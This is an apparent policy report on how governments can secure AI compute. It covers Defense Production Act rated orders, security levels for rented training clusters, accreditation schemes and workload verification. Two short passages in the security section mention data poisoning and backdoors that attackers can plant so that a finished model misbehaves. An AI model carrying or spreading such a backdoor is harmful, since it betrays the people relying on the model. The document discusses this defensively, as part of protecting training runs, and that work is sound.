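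Cloud companies already offer pre-emptible machines, which are spare machines rented at a discount on condition that the company can take them back, in AWS's case with two minutes' warning. A government could pay for priority access to these machines without upsetting customers who have bought guaranteed capacity. But interruptible jobs tend to run on whatever machines are free, so taking over those machines might yield thousands of chips in small groups. For a training run, the agreement would have to name a single cluster and require every customer on it to accept interruption.

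## Legal powers to put government orders first

A standby agreement needs the consent of the supplier and its customers. Without it, a government may still be able to order the supplier to serve it first. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for purposes from missile production to baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. No known order under the Act has covered a training cluster, so lawyers have to infer how rules written for factories would apply to cloud computing.

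### What the Act allows

Title I of the Act covers priorities and allocations. The president can require a supplier to put certain contracts ahead of all others if he "deems [them] necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". These prioritized orders are called rated orders. An allocation goes further, because the government directs how a supplier distributes its materials, services or facilities. For example, it can make a supplier set capacity aside before any particular order arrives. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set the procedures for allocations. The government has hardly used allocations since the Cold War, except for medical supplies in 2020.

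The government can't use the Act to take the machines themselves. The original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Title III lets the president make loans, purchases and purchase commitments to expand the supply of things essential to defence. This makes long compute contracts easier for US agencies, because a purchase commitment under section 303 can run for up to ten years and include advance payments that ordinary procurement law would forbid. The Antideficiency Act still applies, so the agency needs the money before it makes a commitment.

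Under section 303, the government needs an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million on a single shortfall, unless the president waives the limit in an emergency or to avert a severe shortfall. At Axe Compute's three-year price, $50 million buys about 12 million chip-hours, less than half the number needed for the example run of 10^26 operations.

Recent Title III money has gone to other industries. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration is spending a $1 billion fund on pipelines, coal plants and power lines. The Defense Department has requested about $30.4 billion under the Defense Production Act for fiscal year 2027. The largest items listed in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) are chemicals, critical materials and munitions.

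Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets competing companies make voluntary agreements and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Cloud companies could use such an agreement to decide in advance who would supply which machines in an emergency. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Trump made this finding in a June 2026 memorandum, but it concerned munitions and their supply chains (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*).

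### Legal status in December 2026

Most of the Act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap budget bill, moved the date from September 30. The bill became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Congress has let the Act lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. They can arguably still place rated orders under framework contracts that already have a rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. An agency that expects to need compute therefore has a reason to sign a rated framework contract while the Act is in force. The provisions on liability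 and voluntary agreements don't expire.

A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill, H.R. 7688, that would extend the Act to 2031. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as limiting Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The bill would also stop the president from controlling the general distribution of a material for more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). As of August, the Senate had no matching bill. The emergency condition might not constrain a president much, because dozens of national emergencies are in effect at any time, including one over foreign cyberattacks that presidents have renewed since 2015.

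### One rated order from start to finish

Suppose the Defense Department wants 12,900 accelerators on one network for 90 days, enough for the example run, and an American cloud company has a cluster of 20,000, all rented out.

The department first needs a written determination that the programme is necessary or appropriate for national defence. The defence secretary can make this determination for military programmes. A model for military planning would qualify easily, but one for general use across government would be harder to justify.

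Title I requires two further findings only when the government wants to control a material's general distribution in the marketplace. It must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that it can't otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service treats these findings as conditions for any use of Title I, but the Defense Department places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year without making them for each one. The findings would apply if the government wanted to allocate cloud capacity across the whole industry.

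The president has delegated the power to issue ratings. According to the rules reproduced by Lexaris, a legal database, the Commerce Department is responsible for all materials, services and facilities that don't fall under another department, and it lets the Defense Department rate its own orders. Separate rules cover energy, so a rating on the cluster wouldn't automatically secure its electricity.

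The order must include a rating, a delivery date and a statement that it is certified for national defence. Most programmes use the DO rating, and a few of the most urgent use DX, which takes priority over DO. If several agencies placed DO orders for the same cluster, the ratings wouldn't determine which order came first.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2003), which remains in force with amendments, requires a cloud company to accept a rated order from the government and fill it regardless of what it has promised other customers. The company can't charge the government more than other customers. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a cloud company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

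There are some exceptions. A supplier that can't meet the delivery date must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It can also refuse to supply something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. SpaceX could once have made this argument about its AI clusters, but it has since rented capacity to Anthropic, Google and Reflection.

The company then has to move other customers off 12,900 chips. It needs to reschedule only as much unrated work as the order requires, so it has some choice about which customers to move. Those customers lose a service they are already using, whereas a factory's customers would wait longer for goods they haven't received. A customer with dedicated machines might argue that the supplier has already handed those machines over and has no capacity left to sell. No court seems to have decided this point.

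The government pays the contract price. The ban on charging more is hard to enforce when market prices vary as widely as Axe Compute's and SpaceX's. Displaced customers get no compensation from the government, though they would presumably stop paying for machines they can't use.

They would also struggle to win damages from the supplier. Section 707 protects companies from liability for the results of complying with an order under the Act. McDonnell Douglas had delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines while giving priority to military production for the Vietnam War. In 1976 a federal appeals court relied on the Act when it overturned Eastern's $24.5 million verdict against the company. But the Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that section 707 doesn't oblige the government to reimburse a company for its losses. A foreign court might not recognise section 707's protection.

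| Step | Chips bought as goods | Cloud capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by Title I | Settled | Probable, but untested |
| Duty to accept | Settled | Clear if the company sells the service, disputable for machines it keeps for itself |
| Displacement | Settled: other buyers wait | Untested for machines already dedicated to a customer |
| Price | Same as for comparable orders | Few comparable contracts |
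| Liability | Courts have upheld the defence | Untested for interrupted services |

Cloud services are probably covered because the Act defines services broadly. The definition in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) includes any effort needed for the use of an industrial resource or for "other national defense programs and activities". It would be hard to argue that a military training run falls outside this definition.

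Physical goods have another advantage over cloud services. A company that receives a rated order passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a server maker can use the rating to get chips from Nvidia. A cloud company would probably need special permission to use the rating to buy extra chips, because Commerce's rules distinguish between computers a supplier uses and parts it builds into a product.

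### The proposal for a public cloud

The most detailed argument for using the Act to obtain compute is *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024), a paper for Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator. Dodge wants the government to buy chips rather than rent capacity, and to own a cloud that would start with government users and might later open to researchers and the public.

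Dodge argues that GPUs are essential inputs to military AI and so count as an industrial resource or critical technology under Title III. Dodge also relies on Congress's 2003 amendments, which extended the definition of "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure, including computer systems. The president could declare that the market wouldn't supply enough GPUs and buy them with money from the Defense Production Act Fund. If Nvidia had a waiting list, a rated order would put the government at the front. The president would then direct an agency by executive order to build the cloud, perhaps by expanding the National AI Research Resource pilot.

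Congress put $588 million into the fund in fiscal year 2024. At Dodge's price of up to $30,000 for an H100, that would have bought about 19,600 of them, roughly four times the pilot's capacity, but left nothing for buildings, power, staff or any other use of the fund. Jensen Huang's estimate for a complete data centre implies a cost of about $100,000 per chip, so the same money would pay for fewer than 6,000 newer accelerators.

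The legal argument is fairly strong for a military cloud and much weaker for a public one. Title III is meant to build up the domestic industrial base, and buying chips packaged in Taiwan does little for American manufacturing. Dodge could reply that the cloud is itself the domestic capability. Dodge also argues that AI could serve the Act's renewable energy aims by helping the government site wind farms, but that reasoning would cover almost any computer. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that presidents of both parties have already stretched "national defense" to subsidise favoured industries. A cloud for academic research would stretch the term in the same way. Courts usually defer to presidents on defence, but a company with billions at stake would have good reason to sue.

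A priority order takes chips from other buyers. Dodge acknowledges that government purchases could displace important private uses in the short term, and cites a Government Accountability Office warning about makers of lifesaving medical equipment. The harm from a modest purchase would be small, though. The 12,900 chips for the example run, if they were B300s, would amount to less than 0.2 percent of the world's AI compute. Nvidia could spread the delay over many buyers, whereas taking over a working cluster would put the whole burden on a few customers. A government that can wait for installation should therefore use a priority order to buy chips rather than take over a running cluster.

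### Japan and the European Union

Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act, the basis for its cloud subsidies, has no equivalent of a rated order. The Act lets the government subsidise suppliers, ask companies for information and, as a last resort, stockpile a critical product itself, but stockpiling is of little use for chip-hours. In a shortage, a Japanese ministry would have priority only where it had negotiated it.

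The EU has priority orders, but not for computing. Under its Chips Act of 2023, once the Council has declared a crisis, the Commission can require certain European chip factories to fill orders for critical sectors first. These are mainly factories that accepted this duty in return for special status or public support. They don't make leading AI accelerators, and the plant that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden will make less advanced chips. A broader EU emergency law, which has applied since May 2026, lets the Commission ask companies to prioritize crisis-relevant goods, but they can decline if they explain why. EU governments that need compute in an emergency would do better to rely on their rights to EuroHPC's machines.

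Allies can sometimes benefit from the American power. The United States has security of supply arrangements with more than a dozen countries, whose governments can ask the US government to give priority ratings to their defence orders with American companies. This could be valuable because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. But the US government can refuse, and is most likely to do so when its own agencies want the same machines.

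### What an order can and cannot do

A rated order changes who gets served first. It works best for a government that needs a small part of a large supply, such as a few thousand chips from Nvidia's next shipments. It can also speed up the delivery of transformers and generators. Waiting for this equipment may delay a data centre more than waiting for chips.

A rated order doesn't create new capacity. Title III of the Defense Production Act can pay for some, but slowly. In October the Energy Department offered up to $50 million for a power line project in Virginia and West Virginia that should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in two years, according to Roll Call. That would supply about 100,000 accelerators at the power per chip of xAI's Colossus 2, though the line will serve ordinary customers. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported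 that month that experts doubted money under the Act would raise fuel production much.

An order also can't make an ordinary data centre accredited for secret work. If the site lacks the right walls, locks and cleared staff, the government will have priority on machines it can't use for its most sensitive jobs. The government could order an American company to provide capacity abroad, but the country where the machines are could forbid the company to comply. The Act doesn't apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so an order to Nvidia can only change who gets the chips Nvidia receives.

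### How the threat affects suppliers

The possibility of an order gives the government bargaining power. A cloud company may prefer to negotiate a contract, in which it can choose the cluster and the notice period, rather than wait for a rated order. In early 2026, the Pentagon openly applied this pressure when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of Claude.

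The threat also costs customers money. If they expect a 5 percent chance each year of losing their machines for 90 days, they would lose about 1.2 percent of their hours on average. At the illustrative loss of $40 per missed chip-hour used earlier, that is about 50 cents for every chip-hour they rent, or 11 percent of Axe Compute's price. They may ask for a discount or rent abroad instead. Because machines that a company keeps for its own use are exempt, an AI developer can also protect its cluster by never renting any of it out, which would reduce the supply that a government could rent without compulsion.

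There is no good evidence yet on how large these effects are. Defence manufacturers treat rated orders as routine, but those orders rarely stop a service that another customer is using. A government could reduce the fear by publishing its rules for choosing clusters and offering to compensate displaced customers, which the Act doesn't require. If it paid them the full $40 for each of the 28 million chip-hours in the example, the bill would be about $1.1 billion, nine times the rent at Axe Compute's price. Arranging interruptible capacity in advance would then be much cheaper.

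## Security requirements for rented training clusters

A government with priority access to a rented cluster may still be unable to use it for sensitive work, because the owner controls the building, hires the staff and can usually reach every server remotely. The government therefore has to decide which protections it can leave to the owner and which it must control itself.

### What needs protection, and from whom

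Model weights are usually the most valuable thing on a training cluster. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out that weights combine the results of a developer's spending on data, research and computing, while a thief needs little more than inference hardware to use them. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes in 16-bit form, so a thief could carry them on a portable drive.

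The training data may be secret too. A model can memorise parts of its data, so weights trained on intercepted messages need as much protection as the messages. The government also has to stop anyone altering the data, because an attacker can plant examples that make the finished model misbehave.

Research methods are harder to protect, since a researcher can pass on a useful idea in a few lines of code or a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such methods and recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. On a rented cluster, the operator's staff may be able to work out a model's size and the length of its training from job logs alone.

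An attacker may also want to damage the training job by stopping it or inserting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes standards against such tampering, with levels matched to RAND's levels for theft.

Foreign intelligence services are the most capable attackers. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). But a tenant also has to consider criminals, other customers and the supplier's employees. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a three-way trust problem in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and operators worry about malicious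 code from customers. A government that trains its own model is both user and model owner, but it still has to trust the operator.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights, and most later work uses them. Each level is the protection needed against one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
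| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

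To set its five security levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker, then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible. The experts agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals could do than about what states could do, so the top two levels have a weaker basis than the first three.

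RAND wrote for AI companies that control their own security. The tenant and owner of a rented cluster each control part of its security, and an attacker can target whichever is weaker. RAND also warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and that an organisation is much harder to defend if its own country's intelligence services are willing to break in. A government that rents machines abroad should think about the host country's services in the same way.

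### What the top level would take

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo says that no existing data centre can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. Nevo, who led the RAND report, wants the US government to build small pilot sites for inference first, then full-scale sites, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. That figure doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centres. A large ordinary site would also cost tens of billions, based on Jensen Huang's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt.

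*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed requirements. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, data centre companies and security specialists. The draft covers the measures that take years to prepare. It requires a training network with no connection to any outside network. Within that network, the weights must stay in enclaves, each in a single building, where only tested and signed code can run.

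Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. If the limit were 1 megabit per second, an intruder would need about six months to send out 2 terabytes. The limit would also stop the government from sending checkpoints to a second site over the network, so couriers would have to carry encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit might rule out training across several sites.

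The draft lets a company's own security chief approve its site, which is a weak check if the company loses money while the site is closed. A government tenant should insist that its own officials approve the site instead. It can also vet staff better than private tenants can, because it can grant security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet people well enough without government help.

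In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the aim was to make SL5 possible within three years. The SL5 draft's target is 2028 or 2029, with a further six months to implement the measures once a developer decides to. Other standards are also unfinished. For a July 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a US government framework for AI data centres. A government that signs a contract now has to write most of its requirements into it.

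### Layers of protection and who controls them

| Layer | Who controls it | What a government tenant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Owner | Inspect it and set building requirements before signing |
| Staff | Owner | Vet people with access and require escorts for the rest |
| Supply chain | Owner for hardware, tenant for its own software | Approve suppliers and test parts |
| Network isolation | Owner | Specify the design and encrypt its own traffic |
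| Separation from other tenants | Owner | Rent dedicated machines |
| Encryption in use | Chip maker and owner | Check that it works before sending data |
| Keys | Tenant, if the contract and hardware allow | Keep them in its own equipment |
| Remote administration | Owner | Limit who has access and keep its own logs |

Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal the data they are processing. At SL5, the walls have to block these signals, but ordinary data centre standards rarely require enough protection against them, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. Adding shielding to a hall full of working machines is difficult, so the tenant should settle the shielding requirements before construction.

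Staff rules slow repairs, which matters because chips fail often in large training runs. The SL5 draft requires two people with the highest clearance to be in the machine hall at all times, and one of them must accompany any technician who lacks that clearance. The owner therefore needs more cleared technicians than usual, or more spare machines so that repairs can wait.

**Supply chain.** The owner buys the hardware, so the tenant depends on the owner's records of where it came from. An article in CyberScoop recommends tracing parts from the chip factory to installation. It also recommends that contracts with large tenants include checks on hardware and firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device. The tenant is responsible for the programs it brings. In December 2022, for example, attackers got a malicious package into a test version of PyTorch, which many developers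 use to train models.

**Network isolation.** The owner lays the cables and installs the switches, but the tenant can encrypt its own traffic between sites. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. An isolated cluster still needs new training data, which under the draft goes through a separate holding area for screening. Thiergart and colleagues admit that current screening methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

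**Other tenants.** Guo and Tomlinson warn that one customer's data can remain in an accelerator's memory when the next customer's job starts, and that an attacker may be able to break out of a virtual machine into the server beneath it. Dedicated capacity removes most of this risk, but reserved access to whichever machines the provider chooses does not. A standby reserve has a related problem because its machines change users at the start of an emergency. Malicious firmware can survive a full disk wipe, so the operator also has to check the firmware, which delays the government's job.

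**Encryption in use.** Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data inside a protected part of the chip. When the accelerator starts, it measures its firmware and signs the measurement with a key its manufacturer built in. The tenant's server checks the measurement and, if it is correct, sends the key that decrypts the data. An administrator who copies the rented server's ordinary memory then gets only encrypted data.

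This is probably the most useful protection for a tenant, because it reduces the need to trust the owner. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 20 industry, government and research leaders ranked it fourth in importance among possible security measures and ranked tamper-proof hardware for storing weights eighth. But current chips don't meet SL5 requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell relies on the server's main processor for part of its protection, and that commercial designs don't aim to stop physical attacks. An owner with the machines in its building might still get at the data.

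The tenant should keep its encryption keys in its own equipment and require two officials to approve their use. If the contract ends badly, the tenant can destroy the keys and make any stored copies of its data unreadable. Without confidential computing, however, a key has to pass through the server's memory, where an administrator may be able to copy it.

Each server contains a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators remotely restart the machine and change its firmware, even when its operating system is not running. The owner needs this access for maintenance, but an intruder who gets it can bypass most other protections. A government can require a separate network for these controllers, administrators who hold security clearances and work inside the country, and a live copy of the logs.

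Formal approval doesn't guarantee that security requirements work. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems that had been through the department's approval process. American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skills to recognise malicious code. Microsoft stopped the practice after the report.

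### Accreditation

Accreditation is an official decision that a system or facility can handle data of a given sensitivity. The US government uses FedRAMP for unclassified federal data in commercial clouds. The supplier implements a set of security controls, an independent assessor tests them, and an agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can then reuse the approval. FedRAMP has Low, Moderate and High levels, depending on how much harm a breach would do.

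The Defense Department adds its own impact levels to FedRAMP. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information, levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified information, and level 6 covers Secret information. Top Secret work falls outside this scale, and intelligence agencies approve their own systems for it. The building has to meet ICD 705, and rooms that do are called SCIFs. An official normally has to approve the security plan before construction starts and the finished site before anyone uses it.

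France's SecNumCloud qualification scheme, run by the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, covers sensitive data but does not by itself approve a cloud for classified work. Since 2022 it has also required protection from non-European law, and it limits any one non-European shareholder to 24 percent and all of them together to 39 percent. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales that uses Google's technology, qualified in December 2025, about four years after Thales and Google announced their partnership.

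| Approval | What it covers | Rough time for a first approval |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Moderate or High | Unclassified federal data | 12 to 18 months, less on a new automated route |
| Impact levels 4 and 5 | Sensitive unclassified defence data | Several months more than FedRAMP |
| Impact level 6 | Secret data | Often a year or more |
| ICD 705 | Rooms for the most sensitive intelligence | One to two years, including construction |
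| SecNumCloud | Sensitive French public and business data | One to two years, sometimes much longer |

These times vary a lot and partly overlap, and staff clearances can add to them. In early 2025, the US government took about eight months to process a typical Top Secret clearance. An approval covers only the services and sites it names, so a tenant has to check that it includes the accelerators and not just the supplier's ordinary cloud.

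None of these approvals corresponds to a RAND level. Accreditation checks a system against a list of controls for a type of data, while RAND's levels describe which attackers a system should stop. The SL5 draft starts from impact level 6 and adds to it, so a cluster approved for Secret work may still be well short of SL5.

A customer can save time by using a cloud that already has approval. Amazon says it handles authorisation for defence contractors that connect to its Secret cloud from their existing secure facilities, but many contractors don't have such a facility. *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy et al., 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced about 50 mobile SCIFs in September 2026 to make classified contracts easier to take on. These would give staff somewhere to work, but a training cluster needs far more space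 and power.

### The intelligence agencies' chip shortage

In 2026, US intelligence agencies had trouble running the newest AI models because their classified networks lacked suitable sites for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The fullest public account is a New York Times report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*.

The CIA, the NSA and other agencies couldn't test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT, which needed Grace Blackwell chips, because they hadn't set aside enough money in earlier years for buildings that could house the chips. Grace Blackwell combines a general-purpose processor with Blackwell accelerators. A standard cabinet holds 72 accelerators, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. The agencies mostly ran their classified AI on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's Mythos model ran better on the new chips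 but could also use the previous generation.

The White House let the NSA keep using Mythos as a workaround, although the Pentagon had designated its developer, Anthropic, a supply chain threat. Agencies could also work on some problems on their unclassified networks, which use ordinary commercial data centres, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose classified information. More chips alone would not have let the NSA use OpenAI's models, because the company's Pentagon contract didn't cover the agency.

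The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, which Congress still had to approve. It was also redirecting $800 million in existing government funds to get some capacity sooner. A complete data centre costs about $100,000 per accelerator, so $800 million would pay for roughly 8,000 accelerators. In one cluster, they could finish the example training run of 10^26 operations in about 145 days, but the agencies mainly needed them to run existing models.

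The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the agencies would face a significant delay even if Congress approved the funds immediately. Classified data centres are physically separate from commercial ones and must follow stricter rules, so companies could not quickly convert a commercial site for classified work.

There is no public evidence that Congress had approved the $9 billion by early December 2026. The Senate's main defence and intelligence spending bill for fiscal year 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft on November 15. The committee's *Defense, 2027* puts the bill's total at nearly $1.1 trillion, but Congress settles most intelligence spending in classified documents, so the public might not learn of an approval. Meanwhile, the agencies were working under a stopgap budget, which generally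 makes it harder to start new programmes.

### CoreWeave and Leidos

On July 30, 2026, CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos offered an alternative to Amazon. CoreWeave plans to run its AI cloud in SCIF-accredited data centres, where the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies could train models and run inference (CoreWeave, 2026). Leidos would support accreditation, run cyber operations and connect the system to the agencies' work. This division of labour makes sense because CoreWeave knows how to run large clusters of new chips and Leidos has long experience with classified contracts.

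The announcement is much less firm than its headline. The companies "intend" to provide the service and describe its features as "envisioned". They give no number of chips, location, price or opening date, and say what they build will depend on the agencies' needs and federal funding. CoreWeave has therefore not, at least publicly, taken the risk of building before it has orders. Amazon, by contrast, already runs Secret and Top Secret cloud regions.

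The agencies were short of both chips and approved sites with enough power and cooling, so The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) oversimplifies when it concludes that the constraint is clearance rather than chips. A second supplier would still help the agencies, because it would give them an alternative if Amazon raised its prices or delivered late.

### Fewer machines and slower replacement

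Every security requirement reduces the number of clusters a government can use. The 100,000 GPUs that Amazon and Nvidia plan to install for work classified Secret or above would be only about 1 percent of the world's AI compute. With so few suitable machines, suppliers can charge more, and a government that loses one cluster may have no approved replacement.

Accreditation also uses up part of a chip's working life. If the speed of new chips doubles every two and a half years, a cluster that waits 18 months for approval will open about two-thirds as fast as one with the same number of new chips. Renting 12,900 chips for those 18 months would cost about $730 million at Axe Compute's three-year price. A contract should therefore start fees when the government can use the cluster for its intended work, rather than when the supplier installs the chips.

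Strict security can also slow daily operations. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that monitoring methods designed for office networks may not handle the volume of data in AI clusters, and that the computing time lost by stopping a job makes it harder to decide when to stop one after an alarm. Stopping 12,900 chips for a day would cost about $1.3 million at the same price.

The usual reply is that security costs much less if the owner builds it in from the start. Guo and Tomlinson make this argument but give no figures. There is good evidence, though, that late changes are slow. Thiergart and colleagues say that new security features in accelerators take years to develop, and the intelligence agencies found that they couldn't convert commercial sites quickly. The US embassy in Moscow is an extreme example from outside computing. Construction began in 1979 and stopped in 1985 because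 of Soviet listening devices in the structure. The building didn't open until 2000, after the United States had replaced its upper floors.

A rough calculation shows when it is cheaper to build in strong physical security from the start than to add it later. A site for 12,900 accelerators would need about 37 megawatts and, on Huang's figures, cost roughly $550 million to $920 million, excluding Nvidia's hardware. Suppose the security would cost $70 million either way, but adding it later would close the site for six months and lose chip-hours worth about $240 million. Building it in from the start would then be cheaper if the chance of needing it were more than about 23 percent, since 70 ÷ (70 + 240) ≈ 0.23.

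A private owner may think the chance of getting a government tenant is lower than that. IFP, the think tank that proposed Special Compute Zones, adds that AI companies are in a race and fall behind if they spend heavily on security. A government could pay the extra $70 million itself, in exchange for the right to rent the site later.

To keep up with new hardware, a secure site needs spare power, room for new cooling systems and an agreed way to approve each new generation. The agencies' classified data centres had strict security but couldn't take enough of the new chips.

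A government can reduce the accredited capacity it needs by training a model on unclassified data in a commercial cluster, then moving the weights to an accredited site and adapting the model there to secret files. In the earlier example, adapting a 70-billion-parameter model took eight chips about 15 hours. Spies could still steal the weights from the commercial cluster during the main run, though they would not get the secret files. That risk may be acceptable for a model no better than those anyone can download, but not for one more capable than any a rival state has.

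## What a government can see and decide on machines it does not own

A well-protected cluster can still do work that the government renting it doesn't know about or didn't intend. The government has to check that the supplier delivers what it sold, and may also want to know what other customers are doing on the same machines. Legislatures, courts and the public need a way to check what the government does with the capacity.

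| Subject of oversight | Overseer | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Government as customer | Test jobs, site visits, logs | Supplier keeps most of the logs |
| Other users of the machines | Supplier, sometimes on the government's behalf | Identity records, chip-hours, power use | Purpose of the work |
| Government | Legislature, courts, auditors, press | Budgets, contracts, court records | Classified work |

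### What an operator sees without reading the data

An operator knows who signed the contract, who pays, and how many accelerators the customer has and for how long. It also measures power use and network traffic, because it needs both to run the data center. Encryption hides the content of the data but not these measurements.

Training and inference look different from outside the data center. The accelerators in a training run work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Traffic inside the cluster is very heavy, but little of it leaves the building. In inference, small requests arrive in a stream that varies with the time of day.

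An operator can also estimate the size of a training run. Suppose a customer uses 12,900 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 90 days. At peak speed, the chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. If utilisation is between 20 and 45 percent, the run used about 4.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations.

Repeated writes of 14 terabytes to storage suggest checkpoints of a model with a trillion parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a run of 10^26 operations on such a model would use about 17 trillion tokens. The token estimate is the weakest, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they can process more text with the same number of operations.

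The operator can learn a good deal from this about a secret programme's scale and timing, but not whether the model is for translating documents or planning cyberattacks. A government tenant can partly hide the scale and timing by padding its checkpoints and running dummy jobs between real ones, but the dummy jobs use chip-hours it has paid for.

### Identity checks and reports of large runs

A cloud company checks a customer's identity much as a bank does. It collects registration documents, finds out who ultimately owns the customer, and compares the names with sanctions lists. For a large order, it can also ask who will use the machines and for what. Customers who evade the check usually do so through shell companies and resellers, so the cloud company has to follow the chain of subleases to the final user.

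In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. The department had not adopted the rule when President Biden left office a year later. His 2023 executive order on AI had also required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

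Those thresholds would miss many clusters and models today. The 12,900 chips in the example have a combined peak of about 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the cluster threshold, yet they can finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that they will. The Act doesn't apply to models used only for military or national security purposes, so it does little to expose a government's own runs.

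Belfield proposes going further in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs and later submit a risk assessment, which a regulator might eventually have to approve. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres and inspect the chips for tampering. A company that refused would lose the right to build up large numbers of advanced chips. This would be a much stronger incentive for companies that need the newest chips than for those that already have enough.

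### How well anyone can verify a workload

Reports are useful only if someone can check them. In 2020, Copos and Peisert used power readings from a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to identify which scientific programs were running, with precision and recall of up to 95 percent. But the test used known benchmark programs that nobody was trying to disguise.

Even 95 percent accuracy would be too low for a general alarm. Suppose a test catches 95 percent of undeclared training runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of other jobs. If 10 jobs out of 10,000 are undeclared runs, the test will flag nine or ten of them along with about 500 other jobs. An operator could use such a test to decide where to look next, but couldn't fairly shut a customer down on that evidence.

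Random checks of individual chips need fewer assumptions. In one proposal that Belfield describes, from Yonadav Shavit, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that a chip is busy with an undeclared job. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the job. If a fraction f of a cluster's chips is doing undeclared work, the chance of finding at least one of them in n checks is

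1 − (1 − f)^n

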